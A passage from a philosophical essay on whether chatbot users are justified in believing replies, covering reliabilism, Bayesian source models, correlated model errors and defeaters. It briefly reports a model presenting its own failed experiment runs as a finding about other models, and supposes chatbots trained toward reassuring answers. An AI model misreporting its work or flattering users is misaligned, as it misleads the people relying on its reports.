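Goldman later proposed that we keep mental lists of processes we have found reliable or unreliable, and judge a belief by the entry its process most resembles. Clairvoyance resembles the extrasensory perception that most people distrust, so we judge Norman's belief unjustified even after hearing that his power works. This is a plausible account of how people judge beliefs, and it suggests that they will disagree about chatbots, since some will compare them to reference books and others to internet forums. But knowing how other people would classify a chatbot's reply does little to help a user decide whether to believe it.

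Jack Lyons adds that a belief we don't infer from other beliefs is justified only if it comes from what he calls a primal system, such as vision. A primal system develops through learning and innate constraints, and it doesn't work by reasoning that we can introspect. Lyons thinks readers imagine that Norman got his power by a recent accident, in which case it doesn't qualify. Truetemp's implant doesn't seem to qualify either. A chatbot isn't part of its user's mind, so it can't be the user's primal system. Unless some primal system produces our acceptance of what we read, the user would have to infer that the reply is true from other justified beliefs, including some about the chatbot, which is close to what Hume asked for.

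Goldman also suggested that Norman's belief starts out justified but something defeats it. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) develops a reply of this kind, based on the idea that a properly functioning mind monitors its own beliefs. Such a mind might well be suspicious of a belief that appeared from nowhere. A chatbot's output is less likely to arouse suspicion, because it is an ordinary answer to a question the user asked. So this reply could explain why Norman isn't justified and still leave an equally ignorant chatbot user justified.

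Goldman's 1979 paper already required people to use the evidence they have. On his revised account, a belief isn't justified if the person could have used another reliable process, such as recalling something they had learned, that would have led them to give it up. He didn't think this generally required them to gather new evidence. A user who remembers reading that a chatbot is bad at medicines must take that into account, but one who has read nothing about it needn't check. That seems too lenient when checking takes a minute and a mistake could cause stomach bleeding.

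A user can't get the missing evidence just by using the chatbot more, either. In an example by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge indicates, though she has no prior reason to think it works. Each time the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she infers that the gauge is reliable. If it does work, each step seems to meet the reliabilist's conditions, yet she has learned nothing about whether it works, because she never checked the tank in any other way. Some philosophers say this is because her investigation could never have counted against the gauge. A caseworker who has accepted a thousand summaries without finding a mistake is in the same position if they never opened a file.

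### One answer with several error rates

Whether a process is reliable depends on how we describe it. Goldman noticed this difficulty in 1979, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman later developed it into a major objection, the generality problem. In their example, Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree near his house. The process that formed his belief can be described as perception, as vision, or as visual experience of a maple tree on a sunny afternoon. Each of these kinds of process may produce a different share of true beliefs, so a reliabilist has to say which of them determines whether Smith is justified.

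The same thing happens with a chatbot. Suppose it answers 10,000 health questions and someone who knows the right answers marks them all. Its reply about sertraline and ibuprofen, which it gave without searching the web, belongs to every group in this table.

| Description of the process | Answers | Correct | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model on health | 10,000 | 9,800 | 98% |
| This model on drug interactions | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
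| This model on drug interactions, without search | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| This model on interactions between two very common drugs, without search | 50 | 49 | 98% |
| This single answer | 1 | 1 or 0 | 100% or 0% |

If a process has to be right 95% of the time to justify a belief, the person with the sore back is justified if we describe the process as "this model on health", but not if we describe it as "this model on drug interactions, without search". Choosing the narrowest description doesn't help, because it covers only this one answer. The belief would then be justified whenever it was true, even by luck, and unjustified whenever it was false, however carefully it was formed.

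James Beebe's solution, roughly, is to divide processes only by factors that affect how often they lead to truth. For the chatbot, web search and the familiarity of the drugs matter, but the colour of the user's socks doesn't. The right group would then be the 50 answers about very common drugs, unless another factor matters, such as the wording of the question. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson object that Beebe's method may not pick out a single group, or may keep dividing until every group contains only true or only false beliefs.

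Olsson prefers the descriptions that ordinary people give. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people overwhelmingly prefer words like "dog" to "animal" or "labrador" when naming things, and Olsson suggests that they may agree similarly about how someone formed a belief. If a friend asked the person with the sore back how they knew the tablet was safe, the answer would probably be "I asked a chatbot." That description covers every model and every subject, so an overall error rate for it would be of little use.

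In later work, Goldman argued that we can call a process reliable without describing it precisely. If Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots, he can conclude that she has a reliable technique even if he can't say what it is. But his conclusion depends on having watched her, and on her shooting in roughly the same way each time. If he had seen only her free throws, it would be rash to conclude that she could reliably score from the halfway line.

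Some reliabilists reply that other theories of justification face the generality problem too. A follower of Hume does have to decide which past answers to count, but can choose the narrowest group for which they have enough evidence. On Goldman's theory, however, the right group may depend on something the user can't find out, such as whether the chatbot ran a search.

### Opaque computers and signs of reliability

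Scientists who use computer simulations also rely on results they can't fully check. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the elements of it that bear on whether its result is justified, and *essentially* opaque if human limitations make it impossible for that person to know them all. Someone who understands a computer's circuits can follow every step of a program that displays "hello world", but nobody can follow every step of a large language model, which may perform billions of calculations for each word. Schmidt and Blatt say that most advanced computational systems are too complex for any human to check every step.

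Essential opacity is different from secrecy. Even if a developer published everything about its model's training, the model would still perform too many calculations for anyone to follow, including the developer's own engineers.

Nobody could be justified in believing a complex simulation's results if that required checking every step. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, reject this requirement. On their view, computational reliabilism, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable. Unlike Goldman, they also require reasons to think that the methods used to establish its reliability are themselves reliable.

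Durán and Formanek describe four sources of reliability. The first combines verification, which checks whether a program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, with validation, which compares its results with measurements. The second is agreement between differently built models. For example, they cite two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and the other of populations linked by travel, that predicted nearly the same timing for the peak. The third is the record of which techniques have worked before, and the fourth is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak support on its own.

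Language models fit this scheme only partly. A chatbot doesn't solve pharmacological equations, so verification can show that its software runs as intended but not that its advice is sound. Agreement between chatbots with overlapping training text is also weaker evidence than agreement between the two epidemic models. Validation against known answers is more promising, but it has to cover the kinds of questions users ask.

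*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), by Durán and Karin Jongsma, applies computational reliabilism to medical AI and argues that reliability can give us reasons to trust a system without making it transparent. In *Beyond Transparency* (2026), Durán extends the view to machine learning more widely and now groups the "reliability indicators" into three types: the system's technical performance, its basis in scientific knowledge and practice, and its acceptance by relevant communities after debate. For instance, the system BenevolentAI identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers then warned that the drug might harm patients with weak immune systems, and the debate helped establish when to rely on the system's result.

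Durán argues that high accuracy isn't enough to justify believing an AI system's output. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang built a neural network that classified people as criminals or non-criminals from ID photographs. They used more than 1,850 photographs and reported that the network was right about 95% of the time. Durán denies that this justified anyone in believing its classifications, partly because the network had no connection with research on crime. His conclusion seems right, but someone with a simpler reliabilist view could reach it by doubting that the network would be as accurate on other faces, which Durán also doubts.

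Durán also accepts that a system may be reliable in one place but not another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its results matched local doctors' judgement. This illustrates the generality problem, because Watson's overall error rate may differ from its error rate in South Korea. Durán admits that he has no complete answer to how we should weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict.

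### Who has to know that the source is reliable

Durán's 2026 definition requires that people built and maintained the system in line with such indicators, but it doesn't explicitly require the person who believes the output to know about them. This may matter little for a researcher in the community that tests the system, but it matters a great deal for the person with the sore back. If the indicators only have to exist, that person may be no better off than Truetemp would be if a surgeon had tested his implant. If every user must know the indicators and be able to defend them, hardly any user is justified.

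It seems more reasonable to require that someone has the evidence and that the user has some reason to think so. Suppose the head of the benefits office has staff compare 300 summaries with the full files. A caseworker who knows about this check and roughly how it turned out has a reason to rely on the next summary without having read the 300 files. Just assuming that somebody has checked does not give a caseworker this reason, even if the assumption is true.

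Jennifer Lackey's account of human testimony also requires that the speaker be reliable and that the hearer have at least some positive reason to think so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on testimony, this reason can be weaker than reductionists demand, because it isn't the only thing that justifies the belief. It only has to make relying on the speaker not irrational, though it can't rest entirely on other testimony. Someone who reads the alien diary lacks such a reason, so they aren't justified in believing it even if the aliens are scrupulously truthful. Someone with good reasons to trust a chatbot isn't justified in believing what it says about medicines either, if it is in fact unreliable about them.

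This seems to handle the cases better than reliability alone. It explains why Norman isn't justified, and it doesn't require a chatbot user to work out an error rate. A user who has seen the chatbot answer several similar questions correctly may have enough reason to defer to it.

Lackey's view has an awkward consequence. Two users might have the same evidence and read the same reply, yet only one would be justified in believing it, because the developer had replaced the other's model with a worse one that morning. Neither user could tell which of them was justified.

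### Justified, blameless and rational

People who disagree about Norman may be using the word "justified" differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* notes that the word suggests having or giving good reasons, and that some reliabilists avoid it and offer theories of knowledge instead. For a process reliabilist, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually leads to truth. A person is blameless if nobody could fairly criticise them for their belief. A rational decision, as before, is the best one given what the person knows and could reasonably find out.

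Suppose a supplier fakes a chatbot's test results, and a hospital relies on them when it recommends the chatbot to its patients. A patient who believes the chatbot may be blameless and rational, but for a reliabilist the belief isn't justified if the chatbot is often wrong. Philosophers discuss a more extreme version, in which a demon gives people experiences just like ours of objects that aren't there. Many think these people's beliefs are as justified as ours, while some reliabilists say the people are blameless but their beliefs aren't justified.

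Suppose someone downloads an app they know nothing about and takes a risky combination of tablets because the app approves it. The app happens to be excellent. On a simple reliabilist view that counts the app as part of the belief-forming process, the person's belief that the tablets are safe is justified, but even so, it was reckless to act on it. Someone too feverish to think clearly might be blameless for doing the same thing, but their decision still wouldn't be rational.

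Not everyone uses "rational" and "justified" in the same way. *Spectrum Epistemology*, a thesis on BonJour's debate with Goldman, classifies beliefs that have only a reliable process in their favour as rational but not justified. The labels matter less than the difference between having a reliable source and having a reason to rely on it. Reliabilism explains what it is to have a reliable source, but it doesn't follow that someone who relies on one is rational or blameless.

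Goldman does consider people who are still deciding what to believe. Roughly, he says that such a person is justified in believing something if a reliable process available to them would lead from their present state of mind to a justified belief in it. The person with the sore back may meet this condition, but they can't use it to decide whether to believe the chatbot, because they can't tell whether the chatbot is reliable.

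## How much to believe a source of unknown reliability

Someone who can't tell whether a chatbot is reliable can still treat its reply as evidence. If there is a fair chance that the chatbot is reliable, they should usually consider a claim more probable after the chatbot makes it. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology* gives a simple method for calculating how much more probable, using probability theory.

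### Bovens and Hartmann's model

Bovens and Hartmann assume that a source is either reliable and always right on the question at hand, or unreliable and answers at random, regardless of the facts. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, concede that real sources seldom behave like this, but find it a plausible minimal model for a hearer who knows almost nothing about how the source works.

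Let *h* be the probability that the hearer gave the claim beforehand, *r* the probability that the source is reliable, and *a* the probability that an unreliable source would make the claim anyway. The hearer can come to hear the claim in two ways. Either the source is reliable and the claim is true, which has probability *hr*, or the source is unreliable and makes the claim by chance, which has probability *a*(1 − *r*). The claim is true in all cases of the first kind and in a proportion *h* of the second. Once the source has made the claim, the probability that it is true is therefore

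*h*(*r* + *a*(1 − *r*)) / (*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*)),

and the probability that the source is reliable is

*hr* / (*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*)).

Suppose the person with the sore back once heard that antidepressants and painkillers don't mix, and so thinks there is only a 10% chance that an occasional tablet is fine. They have no idea whether the chatbot is reliable, so they give it a 50% chance of being reliable. They assume that an unreliable chatbot would approve the tablet half the time. With *h* = 0.1, *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.5, the chatbot's approval raises the probability that the tablet is fine to 25%.

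The same reply lowers the person's confidence that the chatbot is reliable from 50% to 17%. A reliable chatbot would approve the tablet only if the tablet was fine, which the person thought unlikely, while an unreliable one would approve it half the time whether or not it was fine. Similarly, people who hear a surprising story often believe it a little more than before and trust the person who told it a little less.

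The result depends heavily on the two numbers that describe the source. This table shows the probability of a claim after a single report, starting from 10%.

| Chance that the source is reliable | *a* = 0.01 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.1 | 57% | 12% | 11% |
| *r* = 0.5 | 92% | 25% | 19% |
| *r* = 0.9 | 99% | 68% | 55% |

In the middle column, the result ranges from 12% to 68%, even though the person's prior opinion about the tablet is the same throughout. That spread comes from not knowing the chatbot's reliability. The right-hand column is for an unreliable source that nearly always gives this answer. A chatbot might nearly always give reassuring answers if its developer trained it on the approval of people who like to be reassured.

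### Why invented answers aren't random guesses

The left-hand column looks much more encouraging. Suppose a nurse wants to know which section of a tenancy law sets the notice period. The law has 100 sections, but she can tell from the headings that only ten could be the right one, so she gives each of those a 10% chance. The chatbot says section 21. A source that picked a section at random would name that one only 1% of the time, so *a* = 0.01. Even if the nurse thinks there is only a 50% chance that the chatbot is reliable, she should now be 92% confident that section 21 is correct.

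This is why detail makes human witnesses convincing. If a stranger correctly names a street you know only roughly, luck is a poor explanation. But a language model generates the words that its training made probable, so its wrong answers tend to look right. If newspapers mention section 21 more than all the others, a chatbot that doesn't have the answer might name it 60% of the time. With *a* = 0.6, the nurse's confidence should rise only to 23%, because an unreliable source would often give this answer even though it is just as specific as before.

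Different models often invent the same things, which would hardly ever happen if they guessed at random. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code that several models wrote in the programming language Rust. Of the non-existent modules the models referred to, 55% appeared in the output of more than one model, compared with 25% of the other hallucinations. The paper suggests that gaps in the training data lead different models into the same confusions. A programmer who sees two chatbots recommend the same obscure module could therefore easily be wrong to conclude that it exists.

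### A second source

Suppose the person with the sore back asks a second source they know equally little about, and it also approves the tablet. Each approval is three times as likely when the tablet is fine (0.75) as when it isn't (0.25), so if the sources are independent, each approval multiplies the odds that the tablet is fine by three. The odds start at 1 to 9 (10%) and rise to 3 to 9 (25%) after one approval, 9 to 9 (50%) after two, and 27 to 9 (75%) after three. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, explain in these terms why a story that fits together is more credible when its parts come from independent and partly reliable sources.

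The person's trust in the first source also recovers, from 17% after its own report to 33% after the second and 50% after the third. Madsen tested this U-shaped prediction in experiments with volunteers, who broadly followed it. They trusted a source less when it made an unlikely claim and more as others agreed. Their trust fell again when they learned that the sources had all studied in the same school of thought.

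If the second source copies the first, its agreement adds nothing and the probability stays at 25%. If it is equally likely to copy the first or answer independently, its agreement raises the probability to 32%. That increase is less than a third of what agreement from a fully independent source would produce.

Chatbots from different companies don't copy each other's replies, but their developers trained them on much of the same text. Researchers now have a good deal of evidence about how far the chatbots depart from independence.

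### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each, pairs of models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

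Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

Agreement between such models is still evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and agree on a wrong answer just over 1% of the time, so an answer they agreed on would be right about 98% of the time. Now suppose they are both wrong on 12% of the questions, three times as many as independence predicts, and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, as in the first collection. An answer they agree on is then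 right about 91% of the time, so hearing the second model agree should raise a user's confidence from 80% to 91%.

Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to decide which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs for which the researchers already had trusted verdicts, the three models were right between 91% and 93% of the time. But they all made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. To express what this costs, the researchers used the formula

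*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of models and *ρ* the average correlation. Three models with a correlation of 0.56 carry about as much independent information as 1.4 models. Hossain and colleagues caution that this number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The three models' majority was right 93.3% of the time, little better than each of them alone.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher correlation in forecasting. Across 568 forecasts, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the same formula, consulting all three models is equivalent to consulting about 1.2 independent forecasters.

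*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The correlation across models was 0.59, so 30 estimates from different models were worth fewer than two independent ones. Wrong answer keys can make models appear to share an error, because two models that correctly reject a wrong official answer both count as mistaken. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having wrong answers, and removing them changed the average error by a similarly small percentage.

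A majority of models can also outvote the one that has the right answer. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions reviewed by legal experts in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, and the worst scored 57.7%. If many of the weaker models shared a misconception, following the majority of all 15 could be less accurate than asking only the best one, though few users know which one that is.

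Switching to another brand isn't a dependable remedy. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) used one model to audit another's verdicts and found that, contrary to expectation, an auditor from a different family shared no fewer of its errors. Hossain and colleagues did find a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small ones that anyone can download, but the small ones were right only about two-thirds of the time.

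*HalluScore* (2026), a test of hallucination, is slightly more encouraging. Many models hallucinated on the same difficult questions, but stronger ones such as GPT-5 made more distinctive errors. This is compatible with the findings of Kim and colleagues, who counted only questions that both models got wrong. A model that rarely makes mistakes can share only a few with other models, but those few may still be mistakes that other good models make.

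### Asking the chatbot whether it is sure

Many users who doubt a chatbot's reply ask the same chatbot to confirm it. Roxanne, a character in an example by Jonathan Vogel, makes a purer version of this mistake. She concludes that her fuel gauge works because each reading matches her belief about how much fuel she has, but she formed that belief by reading the gauge. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know it is reliable.

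Cohen considered the principle that a source gives us knowledge only if we already know it to be reliable. This would rule out Roxanne's reasoning, but it again raises Coady's question of how anyone could learn that a source is reliable without first trusting another source. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* sets out two main replies for reliabilists. They can accept that their theory allows bootstrapping and argue that it isn't as bad as it seems, or agree that it is bad and deny that their theory allows it. Whichever reply is right, bootstrapping gives a user no practical help, because it could never expose a bad source.

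Bovens and Hartmann's formula counts each reply only once, which rules out the crudest form of bootstrapping. In that form, a user counts a reply twice, first by letting it raise the probability of a claim and then by crediting the chatbot with having been right about the claim. But Merdes and colleagues conclude from simulations that a version of the formula that updates after each report doesn't solve the underlying problem. The user still has to judge the chatbot by their existing beliefs, which may be wrong, so a chatbot can gain trust by agreeing with the user's mistakes. Suppose the person with the sore back had started out 90% sure that the tablet was safe. The chatbot's approval would then raise their confidence in the chatbot from 50% to 64%, whether or not the tablet was safe.

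How much the chatbot's "yes, I'm sure" adds depends on how often it gives that answer when it is wrong. Suppose it claims to be sure after 95% of its correct replies and 90% of its incorrect ones. The person whose confidence in the reply was 25% should then raise it to 26%. If the figures were 80% and 20%, they should raise it to 57%. The user can't find out which figures apply by asking again, so they need independent evidence that the chatbot is calibrated on such questions, meaning, for example, that the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time. With that evidence, they could more or less adopt its stated confidence as their own and would hardly need the formula.

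There is some evidence that models judge their own work too kindly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models for the research group Epoch AI on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. A model with this preference will tend to approve its own answer even when a better one is available, so its approval is weak evidence. The tasks were much longer than a question about two tablets, though, so the bias may be smaller for a question that short.

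In an earlier round of the same tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It then presented these failures as a key finding about the other models' abilities. Asking it to recheck the results might have helped, but it had already interpreted them once without recognising its mistake.

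More capable models may not judge their own work more fairly. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability didn't reduce models' bias in judging themselves and could make it worse. Using a different model as the judge only partly helps. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

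But models sometimes underrate themselves. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent models to estimate their own scores on a capability index, and their estimates were too low. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, gave itself about the same score as the much smaller Haiku 5.5. The models barely changed their estimates after getting the chance to test themselves. So a user can't correct for a chatbot's self-assessment by always marking it down.

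### One number or a range

The person with the sore back gave the chatbot even odds of being reliable only because they had no idea whether it was. One could object that 50% is the right number for a fair coin, whose behaviour we know well, and that someone with no idea should give a range of probabilities instead.

For a single reply, the range often makes no difference to the result. The formula's numerator and denominator are both linear in *r*, so if the person gives weights to the different values of *r*, only the weighted average matters. Someone who thinks every value from 0.1 to 0.9 is equally likely will arrive at 25%, as will someone who knows that half of all such chatbots are reliable. But the first person has more left to learn, and might discover that *r* is really 0.1 or 0.9, which would move their estimate to 12% or 68%.

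Having no idea how reliable a source is doesn't by itself imply an average reliability of 50%, or any other number. Merdes and colleagues compare Bovens and Hartmann's model with one by Erik Olsson, in which the hearer considers every degree of reliability from always right, through no better than chance, to always wrong. If the hearer spreads their confidence evenly over this range, the source is right half the time on average, and its reply leaves the claim's probability at 10%. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, even odds between a perfect source and a random one mean that the source is right 75% of the time, which raises the claim's probability from 10% to 25%. Two people who both say they have no idea how reliable a source is can therefore disagree about its claim, because only one of them has allowed for the source being systematically wrong.

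The models also give different results when the chatbot contradicts itself. Suppose it approves the tablet on Monday and warns against it on Tuesday. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reliable source never errs, so the chatbot can't be reliable and the probability of the claim returns to 10%. In Olsson's model, the chatbot becomes less reliable but its answers still have some value as evidence, which seems closer to how one should treat a system that is usually right but sometimes wrong.

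For most questions, it would be strange to think a modern chatbot is as likely to be systematically wrong as systematically right. Systematic error is a more serious possibility where a misconception is common. So a user has to draw on what they know about chatbots and the subject to make even a rough estimate of the chatbot's reliability.

A range for *r* also needs evidence, because if *r* can take any value from 0 to 1, the probability that the tablet is fine can be anything from 10% to 100%, too wide a spread to be useful. It seems best to calculate the probability with a single best estimate of *r*, then repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest values that the evidence allows. A person who would skip the tablet at both 12% and 68% doesn't need to find out how reliable the chatbot is.

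## Defeaters: what cancels a reason to believe

Suppose the person with the sore back has a reason to believe the chatbot, perhaps that it scored well on a test about medicines. Then they read that it recently gave someone dangerous advice. The news may be a defeater, but how much it weakens their reason to believe the chatbot depends on what went wrong.

### Kinds of defeater

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters. As Graham and Lyons put it in *The Structure of Defeat*, a rebutting defeater is a reason to think a belief false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to think one's grounds for it inadequate. If a pharmacist says that taking ibuprofen with sertraline is dangerous, that rebuts the chatbot's "An occasional tablet is fine". Suppose instead that the person notices that their phone changed "sertraline" to "cetirizine", a hay fever medicine,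 before they sent the question. This undercuts the reply because it was about a different drug, though the person has learned nothing bad about taking ibuprofen with sertraline.

In the earlier calculation, the chatbot's approval raised the probability that the tablet was fine from 10% to 25%. Discovering the wrong drug name should return it to 10%, while the pharmacist's warning should push it below 10%. Defeat can also be partial. If bad news about the chatbot cuts the chance that it is reliable from 50% to 10%, its approval still raises the probability, but only to 12%.

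In these examples the person is aware of the defeater and has good reason to accept it. Jennifer Lackey holds that even a baseless doubt can defeat a belief. Graham and Lyons disagree, because someone with very strong evidence doesn't lose it when wishful thinking or a brain tumour makes them believe something incompatible. Simion, in *Defeat*, adds that a prejudice against women can't defeat the justification one gets from their testimony. This seems right, because a user who has seen excellent test results but distrusts a chatbot for its silly name still has good grounds for believing it.

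Sometimes a person should have noticed a defeater but didn't. Philosophers call this a normative defeater, though Graham and Lyons point out that the term is used for two different situations. In one, a person has the evidence but fails to draw the conclusion. In Lackey's example, an optometrist tells Alice that her vision is almost completely unreliable, and she dismisses this for no reason. A caseworker would make the same mistake by relying on a summary despite a note in it that 40 pages had failed to load.

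A person may also lack evidence that they should have had. Simion describes a doctor near retirement who has stopped reading about new developments and still believes that stress causes stomach ulcers. The head of the benefits office would be like this doctor if they hadn't read an email from the supplier warning that the software was skipping pages. Goldman's 1979 theory, which doesn't generally require people to gather new evidence, might excuse the head. Simion's would not, because it counts a fact as a defeater if it makes the belief less probable and the person is in a position to know it. A claimant could hardly be expected to know about the email, so the same fact might defeat the head's belief but not the claimant's.

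Finally, a defeater can be a fact that the person has no reason to suspect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives Goldman's example of Henry, who drives through a town full of papier-mâché barns and looks at one of the few real ones. He is justified in believing that he sees a barn, but he doesn't seem to know it, because he would have been wrong almost anywhere else he looked. Similarly, a faulty update might make a chatbot give nearly everyone wrong answers about medicines, while one lucky user reaches a server that still runs the old version. Such a fact prevents knowledge without making the belief unreasonable. It can't guide someone deciding whether to take a tablet, because they have no reason to suspect it.

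Further evidence can defeat a defeater. Suppose a factory visitor sees blue widgets and then learns that a blue light is shining on them. If the visitor picks one up and sees that it is blue in ordinary light, they may believe their eyes again, even though the blue light is still on. Similarly, an accurate report that a chatbot gets medicines wrong can stop being a reason to doubt the chatbot once the user learns that the report concerned a model the developer has since withdrawn.

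### Whether ignorance defeats

At the start, the person with the sore back had no evidence that the chatbot was unreliable, but they didn't know how reliable it was. Michael Bergmann's "no-reason defeater" is the closest thing to a defeater that consists of ignorance. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Johnny believes that he will turn into a zombie when he dies. He can't find any reason for this belief and realises that it is the sort of belief that needs one. So a lack of reasons counts against a belief only if the belief needs reasons, and reductionists and non-reductionists disagree about whether beliefs based on testimony need them.

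Reductionists hold that a hearer who knows nothing about a source has no justification for believing it, so there is nothing to cancel. On the non-reductionist view, the hearer keeps a presumptive right to believe the source, because not knowing about it is no reason to doubt it. Neither side needs to treat ignorance as an undercutting defeater.

A person who never applied for a driving licence and a person who lost theirs are both barred from driving, but they have to take different steps to be allowed to drive. Similarly, a user who knows nothing about a chatbot needs evidence in its favour, whereas a user who has learned of a problem with it has to find out whether the problem affects their question.

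A visitor knows nothing about the reliability of either the stranger who gives directions to the hotel or an unlabelled gauge on an old boiler. Most of us would believe the stranger, but wouldn't believe that the pressure is 3 bar because the gauge's needle points to 3. Non-reductionists can say that the presumptive right to believe covers statements, and that a gauge reading isn't one. Reductionists can repeat Kenyon's point that we know something about how people answer such questions, and add that we know nothing about what the needle is connected to. On both views, we had no reason to believe the gauge in the first place, so our ignorance of its reliability didn't cancel one.

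Christopher Green argues that it makes no difference in itself whether a person is involved. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests treating a speaker much like a telescope, which transmits information about the world in complicated ways. If he is right, the gauge's lack of a mind is not the reason to doubt it. Most people would believe the gauge if it had a label reading "Pressure in bar, checked in May", because whoever wrote the label had presumably examined it. A chatbot's reply resembles a labelled reading because it is in plain English, but the wording was generated by the model, not by someone who had checked the reading.

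If a user knows that a chatbot was wrong about medicines last month, that mistake is at least a partial undercutting defeater for its advice on medicines. But if the presumptive right to believe testimony covered chatbots, the user could still believe a new chatbot, and could keep that right indefinitely by switching to an unfamiliar one after every mistake, which is absurd. A non-reductionist could answer that one chatbot's mistakes are evidence about others built in a similar way. That is a good answer, but it leaves little of the presumptive right for anyone who has heard that chatbots make mistakes.

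A source with a known mistake can also be better than one with no record. Suppose the user has checked 300 of the old chatbot's answers about medicines and found one error. If those questions were a random sample of the kind the user asks, the chatbot's error rate on such questions is very probably below 1.6%. The user has no comparable estimate for the new chatbot.

The inability to assess a source is therefore not a defeater. It still leaves most chatbot users without justification, because they have no default right to believe what the chatbot says. A defeater can also put someone in this position, as when the online pharmacy's customer discovers that a chatbot has been answering. The customer learns nothing bad about the chatbot but loses their reason for believing it.

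### Watching for signs of trouble

Elizabeth Fricker objects that a presumptive right to believe what we are told would excuse hearers from watching for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy. In *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, Herbert (2025) illustrates the worry with Sanford Goldberg's example of Polyanna, who believes everything she is told. When an honest speaker tells her something true, she has no reason to doubt it, so a simple default right would justify her belief. But she would have believed it even if the speaker had shown clear signs of lying.

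Goldberg and Henderson agree that Polyanna is at fault. She isn't sensitive to such signs, and they make that sensitivity a condition of the default right. It needn't involve conscious effort. Goldberg suggests that our minds constantly compare what we hear with what we already believe, and that a conflict can make us stop and think.

Fricker has replied, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the remaining dispute may be only about whether such a view should still be called non-reductionist. But the two positions do seem to differ in practice when a hearer watches carefully and notices nothing wrong. On Goldberg and Henderson's view, the hearer may then believe the speaker. Fricker also requires the hearer to have judged the speaker trustworthy, which takes some evidence.

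Herbert doubts that hearers need to watch speakers to form mostly true beliefs. Bond and DePaulo's review of 384 research samples found that people distinguish lies from truths with accuracy within a few points of 50%, about the same as guessing. Herbert allows that watching may work better outside the laboratory, but argues that it is unnecessary where most people tell the truth. Similarly, someone who draws marbles blindfolded from a jar of 90 red and 10 blue ones will mostly draw red.

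The argument works only if the jar is mostly red. Herbert's evidence for this comes from social norms of truthfulness like those Graham describes. Chatbot users can't rely on those norms, so they need other evidence, such as test results, about how many of the chatbot's answers are true.

As Iizuka's calculation implies, checking the reply itself for signs of error doesn't help if wrong answers look just like correct ones. It can also lead a user to reject correct answers. Suppose 90 of a chatbot's 100 answers are correct, and a user rejects 20 that seem suspicious. If the suspicious answers are wrong as often as the rest, the user keeps 72 correct answers and 8 wrong ones. The answers they keep are still 90% correct, but they have rejected 18 correct ones. Yet this user may satisfy Goldberg and Henderson's condition, because they would have noticed a real sign of error if there had been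 one.

Comparing the reply with what the user already knows is more useful, because it doesn't depend on how the reply looks. The person with the sore back once heard that antidepressants and painkillers don't mix. "An occasional tablet is fine" conflicts with that memory, which is a reason to ask a pharmacist, however convincing the reply sounds. A user who knows nothing about the subject can still check the conditions in which the chatbot answered, such as whether it asked about other medicines or a history of ulcers.

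### When a known error rate defeats

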